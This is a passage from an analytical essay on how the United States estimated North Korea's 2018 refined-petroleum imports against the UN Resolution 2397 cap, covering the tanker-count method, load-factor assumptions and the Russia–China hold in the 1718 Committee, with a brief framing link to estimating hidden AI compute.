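# Estimating North Korea's refined petroleum imports against the UN cap, and what it teaches about estimating hidden AI compute

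## What did Resolution 2397 limit, and who counted the barrels?

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and has tightened them many times. Since 1 January 2018, *Resolution 2397* (2017) has limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum (finished products such as diesel, kerosene and gasoline) to 500,000 barrels a year. Crude oil has a separate limit of 4 million barrels a year.

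Much of the fuel that reaches North Korea never enters the UN's figures. North Korean tankers take it on at sea from foreign ships, and some foreign tankers carry it straight into port. The United States estimated the total by counting arriving tankers and assuming how much each one carried, and in July 2018 it announced that North Korea had already passed the cap. Russia and China did not accept the estimate, and the Security Council's sanctions committee has never declared the cap breached. Any government that tried to enforce a limit on AI chips would face the same difficulty, because people who broke the limit would also hide how many chips were involved.

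### A ban with an exception

The Council wrote the cap as an exception to a ban. Paragraph 5 of the resolution requires every UN member state to prohibit the supply, sale or transfer of all refined petroleum products to North Korea, and forbids North Korea to procure them. It then lifts the ban for up to 500,000 barrels in each calendar year. That figure is an aggregate, so all supplier countries draw on the same allowance, whether the fuel travels by ship, pipeline, rail or road. The exception holds only on three conditions:

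- The supplying state notifies the sanctions committee every thirty days of the amount, with information about all the parties to the transaction.
- Nobody involved in the deal has ties to North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes, to other activities that the Council prohibits, or to the evasion of sanctions.
- The fuel serves only the livelihood of North Koreans and earns no revenue for the weapons programmes.

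In September 2017, after a North Korean nuclear test, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375* (2017) limited the country's refined petroleum imports to 500,000 barrels for the last three months of that year and 2 million barrels a year from 2018. North Korea launched a ballistic missile on 28 November, and in December Resolution 2397 lowered the annual limit to 500,000 barrels before the higher one had taken effect.

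Paragraph 5 also requires the sanctions committee's Secretary to notify all member states when deliveries reach 75, 90 and 95 per cent of the year's cap (375,000, 450,000 and 475,000 barrels). After the 95 per cent notice, states "must immediately cease selling, supplying, or transferring refined petroleum products" to North Korea for the remainder of the year. Sales must therefore stop 25,000 barrels short of the cap, presumably to leave room for cargoes already on their way, and may start again on 1 January.

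The paragraph does not settle which barrels the Secretary should count. The notices depend on the amount "sold, supplied, or transferred" to North Korea, wording that fits smuggled cargoes as well as declared ones. But the only figures the paragraph provides for are the suppliers' own notifications, which the committee must total by month and source country, publish on its website, and update as more come in. The United States relied on the broad wording and counted smuggled fuel toward the cap, while Russia answered that the numbers reported to the committee had not reached it. A lawyer could go further than Russia did and argue that the 500,000 barrels refer only to fuel that meets the three conditions, so a smuggled barrel is illegal but does not count toward the cap. The paragraph also has no rule for converting tons, the unit in which China and Russia report, into barrels.

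### What a finding of breach would add

A ship-to-ship transfer moves cargo from one vessel to another at sea. Oil traders do this routinely and lawfully in many parts of the world, but paragraph 11 of Resolution 2375 bans it with North Korean ships. States must stop their nationals, their companies and ships registered under their flag from taking part in, or helping with, any ship-to-ship transfer to or from a vessel flying North Korea's flag. The ban covers goods of every kind, and the UN Security Council's own table of the sanctions lists its exemptions as "None".

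If a North Korean tanker takes on a single barrel of diesel from a foreign ship in the first week of January, someone has already violated the sanctions, although the total for the year is close to zero. The ban on transfers at sea does not cover a foreign tanker that sails directly into a North Korean port. Paragraph 5 does, because a delivery that no state reports within thirty days fails the first condition of the exception. Either way, an undeclared delivery is unlawful whatever the yearly total.

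The yearly total mattered because the 95 per cent notice comes with an order to stop supplying. If the committee accepted that North Korea had passed the cap, the suppliers who declare their sales and keep to the conditions, chiefly Chinese and Russian, would have to stop until the end of December. Smugglers would face no new prohibition, since everything they do is already illegal. In a September 2018 paper, printed as an annex to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019), the United States argued that all further transfers of refined petroleum must halt. A formal finding might also have shamed some governments into watching their tankers more closely, but paragraph 5 does not require them to. The finding's only legal effect would be on the lawful trade, and so on China and Russia, which both have seats on the committee that would have to make it.

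### The Committee and the Panel

That body is the 1718 Committee (hereafter the Committee), named after the 2006 resolution that created it. Its members are the 15 members of the Security Council, and it decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In the Council itself, only the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution.

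The *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018), published by Security Council Report, a non-profit organisation that follows the Council's work, explains how the committee makes decisions. Much of its business goes through a written "no-objection procedure", in which a proposal passes if no member objects within five working days, or as few as two if the matter is urgent. A member that is not ready to agree can place a hold, which suspends the decision. A hold should normally last no more than six months, with a possible extension of up to three months in "extraordinary circumstances". Because the cap applies to each calendar year, a hold placed in July can delay a proposal to stop sales until January, when the order would have lapsed anyway.

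The Committee could still act by consensus in 2018. On 30 March it sanctioned 27 vessels and 21 companies and other entities, mainly for ship-to-ship transfers of petroleum, and on 16 October it added three more vessels. According to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018), it also approved 15 requests for humanitarian exemptions that year. Its members, including Russia and China, could evidently agree that a particular ship had carried illegal fuel, but they could not agree on the total for all the ships.

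The Panel of Experts (the Panel) helped the Committee by investigating. The Council set up the Panel in 2009 with seven members and later enlarged it to eight. The UN Secretary-General appointed the members in consultation with the Committee. In 2018 they came from China, France, Japan, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, so every permanent member of the Council had a national on the Panel. Each expert had a field. Dmitry Kiku of Russia covered customs and export controls, Jiahu Zong of China covered conventional arms and some weapons of mass destruction, and Neil Watts of South Africa covered maritime transport.

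At least on paper, experts on such panels serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. The UN hires them as consultants, not staff, to protect their independence (Kapoor 2024, *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*). Kapoor also lists interference by member states among the difficulties these panels face, and notes that they work without codified rules, including on standards of evidence. The Panel therefore had no rule for how sure it had to be before it could write that North Korea had passed the cap.

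The Panel gathered and analysed information, reported on violations and made recommendations. It worked under the Committee's direction and had no power to make decisions. In 2018 its members visited 17 countries and sent 387 letters, but they could not force anyone to answer. They wrote repeatedly to Sierra Leone about a tanker under its flag that had met a North Korean ship at sea, and got no reply. The Panel's reports also came late for an annual cap. It delivered its final report on 2018 to the Committee on 1 February 2019, and the Council published it in March. Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024) records that the Panel ceased to exist on 30 April 2024, after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate.

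Paragraph 5 directed the Panel to "closely monitor" how states implemented the cap. It did not assign anyone to estimate unreported fuel.

### Fuel that nobody declares

The official count is the sum of the deliveries that supplier states report to the Committee. It may record those deliveries accurately and still fall far short of what North Korea receives, as one cargo from October 2018 illustrates.

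On 28 October a tanker named the Ocean Explorer pumped 57,623 barrels of petroleum products, worth about $5.7 million and equal to more than a tenth of the annual cap, into another tanker, the Yuk Tung. The Committee had already put the Yuk Tung under sanctions in March for supplying a North Korean tanker, so no reputable company should have dealt with it. But its crew had painted a new name on the hull and were broadcasting the identity number of a different ship, the Hika, over the automatic identification system (AIS), the radio system ships use to report their identity and position. The real Hika had been on a beach in Bangladesh since 9 October, waiting to be scrapped. The Panel traced the paperwork and found that Hin Leong, a large Singapore trader, had sold the fuel to a second Singapore company. That company was dealing with a firm registered in Belize and apparently located in Taiwan,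 whose documents named a client in the United Arab Emirates.

The Panel concluded that Hin Leong had not known who would receive its fuel. The company had a reputation to protect, but it believed the oil was going elsewhere, and anyone further along the chain who knew better had good reason to keep quiet. It is therefore hard to see which government could have filed the thirty-day notice for this cargo. The same is true of the trade in general. In September 2018 the United States pointed out that the Committee had received no report, from North Korea or any other state, of the transfers the United States had described.

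Even when a state reports such a delivery, the notice can be of little use. In December 2019 Sierra Leone's maritime administration wrote to the Committee's chair about deliveries to North Korea by five tankers under its flag. According to the Panel's next report, the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020), none of the notices came within the thirty days, and at least four of the five ships had made other deliveries that nobody had reported. One of the five, the Sen Lin 01, had called at the North Korean port of Nampo at least 15 times between January and July.

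Most governments tell the Committee very little. By the end of 2018, the UN's 193 members had sent it 66 reports on how they were carrying out Resolution 2397. These reports cover laws and enforcement, not barrels, so they are only a rough sign of how much the Committee hears. Little had changed by March 2024, when the UN Security Council's *Chair's statement* (2024) again reminded "a large number" of states that their reports were missing.

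Tankers have to come into port, and this leaves evidence that doesn't depend on honest reporting. The main terminal is at Nampo, in the Taedong River, where a tanker moors at a buoy and pumps its cargo through an underwater pipeline to storage tanks on the shore. The United States gave the Committee tables of port calls (observed arrivals of a ship at a port) for 2018. Each row lists the port, the tanker's name, its tonnage and the month. The An San 1, for example, appears at Nampo at least five times between February and May, with a tonnage of 3,003. The tankers listed range from about 900 tons to nearly 5,000.

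These figures are deadweight tonnage in metric tons, the total weight a ship can carry, including its own fuel, stores and crew as well as cargo. The An San 1 therefore could not have delivered 3,003 tons of diesel even with full tanks, and a port call alone doesn't show how full the tanks were.

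## How did the United States turn tanker sightings into barrels?

The United States could watch tankers arrive, but it could not measure what was in their tanks. It therefore ran the same calculation three times, assuming that every ship was one third full, then half full, then fully loaded. It sent the results to the UN Panel of Experts on 6 July 2018 and to the Committee on 12 July. The Panel's final report on 2018 reproduces the American table in an annex, so anyone can redo the arithmetic (UN Panel of Experts, 2019).

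### From a ship to a number of barrels

The method has four steps:

1. Analysts spot a tanker at a North Korean port and work out which ship it is. They count each port call as one delivery.
2. They look up the ship's deadweight tonnage.
3. They multiply the tonnage by a load factor, the share of it that they assume to be delivered cargo. This gives tons of fuel.
4. They multiply the tons by a conversion factor, the number of barrels in a ton, and add the result to the running total.

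Go (2020), in *Not Under Pressure*, a study of sanctions evasion for the Asan Institute in Seoul, traces the sightings to satellites and other remote sensors, and the tonnages to published shipping databases. In one line, the calculation is:

total barrels = sum over all port calls of (deadweight tonnage × load factor × conversion factor)

Each of the three scenarios applies one load factor to every ship, either one third, one half or 90 per cent. The table does not state a conversion factor, but dividing its barrels by its tons gives 7.7 in all three columns. At that ratio, a litre of fuel weighs about 0.82 kilograms, which is heavier than gasoline and a little lighter than diesel, so the figure would suit a mixture. The American papers refer only to "refined petroleum products" and do not break the cargoes down by type.

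The Sam Jong 2 is a North Korean tanker of 2,507 tons. If it was one-third full, it delivered about 836 tons, or about 6,435 barrels at 7.7 barrels per ton. If it was half full it delivered 9,652 barrels, and at 90 per cent it delivered 17,374. The table lists seven arrivals of the ship at Nampo between January and May and assigns the same load to each, so over five months it accounts for about 45,000, 67,600 or 121,600 barrels, depending on the scenario.

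The load and conversion factors are the same for every ship, so the sum equals total tonnage × load factor × 7.7. The analysts' observations affect only the total tonnage, and the other two numbers are assumptions.

### Eighty-nine port calls

The July table covers 1 January to 30 May 2018 and lists 89 port calls with a combined capacity of 197,349 tons. Adding up its rows month by month gives the following, with barrels rounded to the nearest whole number:

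| Month in 2018 | Port calls | Capacity (tons) | Barrels if one third full | Barrels if half full | Barrels if 90 per cent full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 | 35,371 | 90,786 | 136,178 | 245,121 |
| February | 13 | 29,672 | 76,158 | 114,237 | 205,627 |
| March | 22 | 47,782 | 122,640 | 183,961 | 331,129 |
| April | 18 | 42,824 | 109,915 | 164,872 | 296,770 |
| May | 21 | 41,700 | 107,030 | 160,545 | 288,981 |
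| Total | 89 | 197,349 | 506,529 | 759,794 | 1,367,629 |

If the tankers were 90 per cent full, North Korea would have passed the 500,000-barrel cap in March. If they were half full, it would have done so in April, and if they were one-third full, in May. The one-third estimate is only 6,529 barrels over the cap, about as much as the Sam Jong 2 would deliver in one visit at that load.

The low case exceeds the cap by so little that rounding matters. Its column is headed "33% Laden", but the July figures come from dividing each tonnage by three. In September the United States multiplied by 0.33 instead, and the UN Panel of Experts noticed that the two sets of figures did not match. Multiplying the July tonnage by 0.33 gives about 501,460 barrels, which is still over the cap, but by less than 1,500 barrels.

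Only 23 ships made the 89 calls. The table marks 14 of them as designated (under sanctions), and those 14 made 67 of the calls, so the analysts were mostly following ships that governments already knew about. Nampo, on the west coast, received 71 of the calls. East coast ports received the other 18, with eight at Wonsan, four at Chongjin, and three each at Najin and Hamhung.

The table gives only the month of each arrival, which makes double counting hard to rule out from the table alone. The tanker Sam Ma 2, for example, appears three times in April, at Hamhung, Chongjin and "Chongji". The last two rows could describe two visits to Chongjin or one visit entered twice. The United States said its September table listed the port calls by date, which would settle such cases.

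News reports of the July submission gave different totals. A Reuters story on the shipping site gCaptain (2018) gave the highest, 1,367,628 barrels. Reuters also wrote of 89 tankers, but the table lists 89 arrivals by 23 tankers. An AFP story, published as Newsweek Pakistan's *Confidential U.S. report accuses Pyongyang of violating sanctions with illegal oil imports*, gave the middle total as a minimum, "at least 759,793 barrels", but the American minimum was 506,529. *North Korea likely did 89 illegal ship-to-ship transfers in 2018* (Katzeff Silberstein, 2018) relayed an NK News account that more carefully presented the highest total as an upper-end estimate.

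### Why one third, one half and 90 per cent

In these papers, "fully loaded" means 90 per cent of deadweight tonnage, because deadweight includes fuel, stores and crew as well as cargo. For the An San 1, the remaining tenth is about 300 tons. The United States did not give this reasoning in the table, but in the document that Reuters saw it equated "fully loaded" with "around 90 percent laden".

The reason for the low case appeared a year later. In a footnote to its August 2019 report, about a new American estimate built on the same three scenarios, the UN Panel of Experts (2019) described one third as the "likely minimum economically viable amount of cargo for a tanker". The idea is that the owner pays much the same for fuel and crew whether the ship returns from a meeting point at sea full or nearly empty. The risk of someone photographing the ship is also the same, so below some load the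 trip is not worth making.

This argument relies on what a sensible smuggler would do, and the footnote gives no calculation to support it. North Korea may not have judged its tankers by commercial standards, since it needed the fuel and could not buy more openly. The Panel's reports also include photographs of small unmarked vessels pumping fuel into North Korean tankers in 2018, and one such boat might not fill a third of a 3,000-ton ship. But a tanker can stay out and meet several suppliers. The August 2019 report describes the An San 1 taking transfers on two consecutive days that May, each lasting about an hour and a half. One third seems a cautious guess for the average over dozens of voyages, but any single ship could have carried less.

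Nobody seems to have published a reason for the half-full case, and it looks like a plain middle value.

At least one voyage has a measured cargo to compare with the assumptions. According to the US Treasury, a foreign tanker called the Shang Yuan Bao transferred 1.7 million litres of refined oil, about 10,700 barrels, to the North Korean tanker Paek Ma in the spring of 2018. Go puts the cargo at 1,504 tons, or about 67 per cent of the Paek Ma's 2,250. The American method would give the same ship 5,775 barrels in the low case, 8,663 in the middle case and 15,593 in the high case, so the actual cargo fell between the middle and high cases. Go uses an average of 70 per cent for the whole fleet, reasoning that crews avoid filling tanks to the top during a dangerous transfer at sea, while tankers that sail straight into port probably arrive fuller. At 70 per cent, the 89 port calls come to about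 1.06 million barrels. One cargo is limited evidence for an average, but it makes the one-third case look low.

### What the United States added in September

On 17 September the United States gave the Committee a second paper. It had counted at least 59 more deliveries between 1 June and 18 August, bringing the year's total to at least 148. In July the United States had written that the tankers called in port "likely to deliver" fuel, but it now wrote that all 148 calls involved unloading fuel from banned ship-to-ship transfers.

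That change matters a great deal because the method counts every arrival as an import, but a tanker could also enter port for repairs or shelter, or to move fuel from one North Korean harbour to another. The September evidence was meant to rule out these explanations. Its strongest part concerns the offshore moorings at Nampo, where an offloading buoy connects the ship to an underwater pipeline. The terminal on shore has a rail transfer point and a filling station for tanker trucks. According to the American paper, the tankers in the images use these moorings only for refined petroleum. A ship tied up at the buoy is therefore much better evidence of a delivery than a ship somewhere in the harbour.

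The paper included an image of the whole port, with several tankers at anchor, apparently waiting, and three images of single ships at an offloading buoy: the Mu Bong 1 on 16 June, the Yu Jong 2 on 21 July and the An San 1 on 17 August. It described each ship as "fully loaded" and in the process of delivering. It did not explain how the analysts could tell, though a full tanker sits visibly lower in the water than an empty one. If they were right, three ships fit the 90 per cent scenario. But the United States chose which images to submit, so these three cannot show how full the other 145 ships were. The paper's list of attachments also mistakenly labels all three pictures "Mu Bong 1".

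Three picture sequences, labelled storyboards in the paper, trace where the fuel came from. Each follows a North Korean tanker as it leaves port, meets a foreign ship at sea and returns to unload. The Myong Ryu 1 and the Paek Ma both met the Shang Yuan Bao, then registered in Panama, and the Mu Bong 1 met the Xing Ming Yang 888, registered in Sierra Leone. The Panel dated the Paek Ma's meeting to 18 May, so this may well be the voyage for which the Treasury had a volume. The company running the Shang Yuan Bao replied to the Panel that its ship had been supplying drinking water through the oil hoses, and the company behind the other foreign ship gave the same explanation. Few readers will believe them, but the photographs show only that a hose joined the two ships, not what flowed through it or how much.

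In another annex, the UN Panel of Experts (2019) traced a delivery by the Wan Heng 11, which at 4,983 tons is the largest ship in the July table. The tanker met the Russian-flagged Patriot on 10 April, with both ships' AIS transponders apparently off. The Patriot began transmitting again later that day, and a change in its reported draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline) indicated that it had discharged cargo. Five days later the Wan Heng 11 was unloading at Nampo. That call counts for 12,790, 19,185 or 34,532 barrels, depending on the load factor. In principle, analysts can calculate a cargo's weight from the change in draught and use it instead of an assumed load factor, but the Panel did not publish such a figure.

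The totals that the United States announced in September are harder to reconcile than those from July. At the UN Security Council's *8353rd meeting* (2018), held the same day, US ambassador Nikki Haley said that North Korea had obtained at least 800,000 barrels in the first eight months of the year, and that the true figure was probably four times the annual cap. Her two figures are consistent, because the high case in the three-scenario method is always 2.7 times the low one, and 2.7 times 800,000 is 2.16 million barrels, or 4.3 times the cap. The written paper, however, put the fully laden total at "almost six times" the cap, or close to 3 million barrels. For 148 deliveries to reach that total, the average ship would have to be about a third larger than the average in the July table. Even filling every ship to 100 per cent of its tonnage would not close the gap. "Almost six times" therefore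 looks like an overstatement, and the method supports Haley's figure of four times.

The government later applied the method to all of 2018. The U.S. Treasury's *Updated Guidance on Addressing North Korea’s Illicit Shipping Practices* (March 2019) counted at least 263 deliveries that year and estimated that they would total 3.78 million barrels if the tankers were fully laden, more than seven and a half times the cap. That is about 14,400 barrels per delivery, close to the 15,400 in the July table. The advisory gave only this high case. Dividing it by 2.7 gives a low case of about 1.4 million barrels, which is well above the cap, whereas the margin in May was thin.

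### Deliveries nobody saw

The words "at least" are the method's only allowance for missed deliveries. The American calculation does not include a detection rate, which amounts to assuming that the analysts detected every tanker. If they detected only 80 per cent of the port calls made by 18 August, the true total would be 185 rather than 148. The three scenarios vary how full the ships were but use the same number of arrivals, so the high case is not an upper bound.

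The United States probably missed some arrivals because the crews were trying to avoid detection. North Korean tankers often switch off their AIS transponders and paint over their names. On 29 June 2018 the An San 1 was disguised as the "Hope Sea" of Freetown. The Panel also published pictures of tankers disguised as dry cargo ships, with false hatches of wood and canvas lashed to the deck. Analysts who mistook such a ship for a coal carrier would have left it out of the table.

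The faster pace of recorded arrivals is hard to interpret for the same reason. The analysts counted 89 arrivals in the 150 days to 30 May, or one every 1.7 days, and 59 in the 79 days to 18 August, or one every 1.3 days. More fuel may have been arriving, and the Panel did conclude, from its own investigations and information from four governments, that illegal transfers accelerated in 2018. But the pace would also have increased if the United States had begun to watch the ports more closely.

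The July total also leaves out the fuel that suppliers declared. By the time of the submission, China and Russia had reported some 14,000 tons for the year, according to the Reuters story, or about 108,000 barrels at the American conversion factor. If none of that fuel arrived in the 89 port calls, adding it raises the low case from 506,529 barrels to about 614,000. The United States reads the cap as covering declared and undeclared fuel together, so in July it could have claimed a much larger margin over the cap than it did.

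## Why was the cap not declared breached in 2018?

The American tanker count could halt fuel sales to North Korea only if the Committee accepted it, and the Committee never did. Russia objected within a week, China supported the objection, and the delay lasted past the end of the year the request covered. Both governments had an interest in the outcome because they were the main declared suppliers. But one of their arguments was correct, because the United States had assumed the size of the cargoes without measuring them.

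### The request of 12 July

The United States submitted its figures during a diplomatic thaw. On 12 June 2018 President Donald Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, met in Singapore and committed their countries to work towards "complete denuclearisation". They did not define the term or set a timetable (Security Council Report, *August 2018 Monthly Forecast*, 2018).

Governments disagreed about what the summit meant for sanctions. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had met Kim on 31 May and called for sanctions to be lifted gradually. After the summit, China proposed that the Security Council declare its "willingness to adjust the measures" against North Korea, and the United States blocked the statement, according to AFP's *Russia, China urge delay as US seeks to cut off oil* (2018). The Americans believed that pressure had led Kim to negotiate and should continue until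 he had disarmed. On 6 July, the day the United States sent its tanker figures to the Panel, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo landed in Pyongyang for follow-up talks. North Korea afterwards complained of "gangster-like" demands.

Six days later the United States asked the Committee for a public note telling all UN member states that North Korea had breached the cap, and for an immediate halt to all transfers of refined petroleum. "These sales and any other transfer must immediately stop", it wrote (Nichols, 2018, *U.S. accuses North Korea of U.N. sanctions breach*), referring to the sales that Russia and China had declared. It also asked the Committee to urge "enhanced vigilance" against North Korean attempts to obtain fuel (VOA, 2018, *Russia, China Delay US Push for Halt of Refined Petroleum*).

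The request went through the no-objection procedure, so it would pass without a vote or debate unless a member objected by noon on 19 July. The United States was therefore asking 14 other governments to adopt its estimate as a finding of the Committee within seven days. Yet the document said only that the United States "believes" North Korea had breached the cap, and the US letter to the Panel said "in our estimation".

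### The hold

Diplomats told the Associated Press that Russia placed a hold shortly before the noon deadline and China quickly supported it (*UN diplomats*, The Korea Times, 2018). The hold delayed action for six months, until 19 January 2019, when an order to stop selling for the rest of 2018 would already have expired.

The Russian and Chinese missions gave their reasons in messages that AFP saw. Russia was seeking "additional information on every single case of 'illegal' transfer of petroleum", with the word "illegal" in quotation marks. China asked for "additional factual information to facilitate all states to study and make judgment". In these messages, neither mission disputed a particular port call or offered a different total.

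Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, rejected the requests the next day, saying "We don't need any more information" (Katzeff Silberstein, 2018, *China and Russia blocked US request for North Korea oil suspension*). She asked whether the two countries were telling the world "that they want to continue supplying this oil".

Her question ran together two different trades, because the halt would have stopped only the sales that Russia and China declared. On the American figures, the 108,000 or so barrels they had declared by July were between 7 and 18 per cent of all the refined fuel that had reached North Korea, depending on how full the smugglers' tankers were. (The two counts cover slightly different periods, so the shares are rough.)

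### Russia's note and the midterm report

On 30 July Russia sent the Panel a note asking it to clarify the American "projection". Russia also argued that, according to the numbers reported to the Committee, the cap "had not been officially reached", so there were no grounds for suspending supplies. The quoted words come from the Panel's summary of the note in its final report on 2018, which the UN Security Council published in March 2019.

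The dispute then spread to the Panel's own work. In early August the Panel gave the Committee its confidential midterm report, which soon leaked to journalists. The report included the American estimate that North Korea had obtained more than 500,000 barrels in five months, according to DW's *Confidential UN report*. Russia objected to parts of the text, complained about the leaks, and held up the report's release on 30 August. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said only that Russia disagreed with "certain elements". A diplomat told AFP that the objection concerned the passage on the oil cap, according to DW's *Russia stops release of UN North Korea report* (2018).

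The Panel had to send the report to the Security Council by 7 September. Before sending it, the Panel adopted some of Russia's amendments, and the United States then objected to publishing the amended version. Security Council Report's *DPRK/Non-proliferation Briefing* (2018) describes these events and notes that the Panel's final report for 2010–2011 also stayed unpublished, because of Chinese concerns.

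Haley accused Russia of forcing the Panel to hide evidence against Russian companies and ships. One diplomat said that the new text left out some references to Russians accused of breaking sanctions (RFE/RL, 2018). Nebenzia replied that the section on a Russian company remained unchanged in a confidential appendix. By both accounts, material about Russian violations had been removed from the part of the report that the public would read, but they differ on whether this was censorship. Nebenzia said that the Committee's rules allow governments to comment on drafts, and that the American delegation's own expert had accepted the compromise a day before the United States withdrew its agreement.

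As a result, nobody outside the Council could officially read the Panel's work on smuggling in the first half of 2018. The report was still unpublished at the end of October, according to Security Council Report's *November 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018). By then the United States, which wanted the world to accept its case on smuggled oil, was blocking the report.

### The meeting of 17 September

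Haley held the Council's rotating presidency in September and called a public meeting on the 17th. The same day, the United States gave the Committee its second paper, in which it raised the count to 148 deliveries and blamed the continuing smuggling on "the inaction of the 1718 Committee" and on Russian and Chinese objections. That charge is hard to defend, because declaring a breach would have bound only the lawful suppliers.

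At the meeting, Haley said Russia had stopped the Committee from declaring that North Korea had exceeded its quota. "Russia has been cheating", she said, and gave the example of the Patriot, a Russian tanker filmed in April transferring fuel to a ship under UN sanctions. Nebenzia answered that the Panel's original draft had itself found no violation by the Patriot. He also said Russia had been waiting two months for the information it had requested on the quota. The United States had answered that day with its new paper, which did not contain what Russia had asked for.

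China's ambassador, Ma Zhaoxu, did not mention the American estimate. He said that China regularly reported the fuel it supplied and would punish any Chinese citizen or company that broke the resolutions. He reminded the Council that the resolutions also provided for easing sanctions as North Korea disarmed.

All 15 members spoke, and the transcript published by the UN Security Council shows little open support for the American total. Many delegations expressed alarm about ship-to-ship transfers and defended the Panel's independence, but the United Kingdom was the only other member to endorse the American claim about the cap. Its ambassador, Karen Pierce, said the cap had "likely been breached". Japan, which attended as a guest without a vote, agreed with the United States outright.

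Two Council members with no stake in the oil trade raised the problem of measurement. Kazakhstan's ambassador said it was imperative to ensure "full proof and the veracity of all the facts", including the statistics. Côte d'Ivoire's ambassador called the method of counting the "main blocking factor" in the impasse over the midterm report, and wanted all Council members to agree on how to calculate the quantity of refined oil that North Korea may import. The Council had set the cap in December 2017 without agreeing on how to measure undeclared fuel, so members were trying to settle the method when they already knew what result each method would give.

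Four days later Russia replied in writing that the American information was "fragmentary" and that this, together with "the result of the US computer modelling", was not enough for a decision to stop all exports before the end of the year. It said the Committee would first need "a full investigation and corresponding conclusions" from the Panel. According to a UN summary, Pompeo told a ministerial meeting of the Council on 27 September that North Korea had already broken the cap. At the same meeting, Lavrov and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, argued that easing sanctions should be considered.

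### What the Panel concluded

Russia had asked for the Panel's conclusions, and the Panel wrote in its final report on 2018 that it "lacks the definitive evidence to conclude that the cap has been breached". It added that since September it had found transfers becoming more frequent, and that a single transfer to the Yuk Tung in October came to more than 57,000 barrels.

The Panel did not adopt the American figures as its own, but it also did not find that North Korea had stayed under the cap. It described the figures in the body of the report, printed them in full in an annex and called the July volumes "a conservative estimate" in a footnote. In the summary, the Panel used much stronger language, writing that illegal transfers made the sanctions ineffective "by flouting the caps" on petroleum products and crude oil. A reader of the summary alone would think that the Panel had found a breach.

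The two passages are consistent if "flouting" means ignoring the conditions attached to the cap, as every undeclared delivery does. Experts from rival countries may also have settled on a careful sentence in the body and a bolder one at the front. No published account explains the drafting. The Panel's Russian, Chinese and American members all signed the letter submitting the report, which records no dissent from the paragraph on the cap, although a footnote gives one member's objection to a different matter.

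### Does undeclared fuel count?

In its July note, Russia treated the sum of declared deliveries as the official total. On that reading, undeclared fuel does not count towards the cap, so suppliers could keep North Korea's official total below it indefinitely by not reporting their deliveries, even though failing to report is itself a violation.

The text of Resolution 2397 does not require this result, because its wording on the warning notices also fits smuggled fuel. Russia's reading is easier to defend on administrative grounds. The Committee's Secretary has to know when to tell every country to stop selling, and the declared total is the only number that all the governments involved accept. If the Secretary adds estimates, someone has to decide whether to assume the tankers were a third full or 90 per cent full. In the July estimates, assuming 90 per cent instead of a third moved the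 date of the breach from May to March.

Russia did not hold for long to the position that only declared barrels counted. It asked for details of "every single case" of smuggling and for the Panel to investigate, and both requests make sense only if undeclared barrels could count once proved. This was not necessarily bad faith, since lawyers often argue in the alternative. But by 21 September Russia's case rested on the evidence, and the parts of its letter that the Panel quoted did not mention the declared total.

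### Was the evidence good enough?

The "computer modelling" only meant multiplying a ship's tonnage by an assumed load, but the complaint behind the phrase was sound. The United States had not measured the cargoes or shown the Committee pictures of most of the deliveries. By its own count, it had provided two tables and ten images and storyboards for 148 port calls. Only the three storyboards followed a tanker from a meeting at sea to an unloading point.

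The Panel met the same problem with the Patriot. In August an unnamed government reported that the ship had also supplied two North Korean tankers, the Chong Rim 2 and the Chon Ma San, in mid-January, but it gave the Panel no images of these transfers. The American table lists both tankers as arriving at Nampo in January, which is consistent with the report but does not prove it. Russia replied that the owner, the Gudzon Shipping Company, had chartered the Patriot to another firm in 2017 and could not have given orders for the voyage. The reply did not address whether the fuel had changed hands. The Panel wrote to Gudzon and to the other firm, which it described as Gudzon's affiliate, and received no answer.

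The Americans replied that uncertainty about the tankers' loads did not matter, because imports exceeded the cap in every scenario they had run. In July this was true only by a thin margin. By September the argument was much stronger, because the average tanker would have had to arrive about four-fifths empty to keep the total below 500,000 barrels. Although each ship's cargo was uncertain, it was less uncertain that 148 ships together had exceeded the cap. Russia's objection was correct about individual deliveries but considerably weaker about the total, which was what the Committee had to judge.

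Russia's proposed case-by-case standard was also nearly impossible to meet. At the average loads in the July table, it takes between 33 and 88 cargoes to deliver 500,000 barrels. The Panel could trace the paperwork for the Yuk Tung's cargo because the trader that sold it, Hin Leong, handed over its records. Most of the people the Panel wrote to about other tankers sent implausible explanations or did not reply, and it had no power to compel them. Under Russia's standard, North Korea could have exceeded the cap many times over before anyone finished documenting the cargoes.

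More evidence arrived on 30 November, four months after the hold, when a government gave the Panel images of North Korean tankers taking on cargo at sea between 2 June and 9 August, some of them on consecutive days. In several cases the supplying vessel was small and nobody could identify it. Had the images arrived earlier, they would have helped to answer Russia's July request, although they showed transfers and not volumes.

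On the evidence available in September, North Korea had more likely than not passed the cap, and probably by a wide margin. But neither the resolution nor the Committee's rules specified how probable a breach had to be before the Committee could act, so the United States could call its case overwhelming and Russia could call it insufficient without either breaking a rule.

### Who could decide

A different decision procedure might have given a different result on the same evidence. The Committee's mandate is to "examine and take appropriate action regarding alleged sanctions violations", according to its annual report for 2018, issued by the UN Security Council. Because the Committee works by consensus, one member could block a finding without showing that the finding was wrong. The hold left the American estimate neither accepted nor rejected.

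Paragraph 5 mentions no vote on the Secretary's warning notices, so it seems the Secretary could have issued them based on the American tables, without the Committee's agreement. But a UN official would then have had to choose a load factor that two permanent members of the Council disputed, which probably explains why nobody took this route. The United States itself asked the Committee to act.

Poland's ambassador, Joanna Wronecka, blamed the committees' procedure on 17 September. She said that their guidelines often left chairs no room to act, even on procedural questions, and that this "can be easily used to obstruct" the committees' work. Russia and the United States both used the power to block that summer, and each accused the other of abusing it. The United States stopped the midterm report by objecting under the same kind of no-objection procedure, and it had already blocked China's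 statement on easing sanctions in the Council.

### The suppliers' interest

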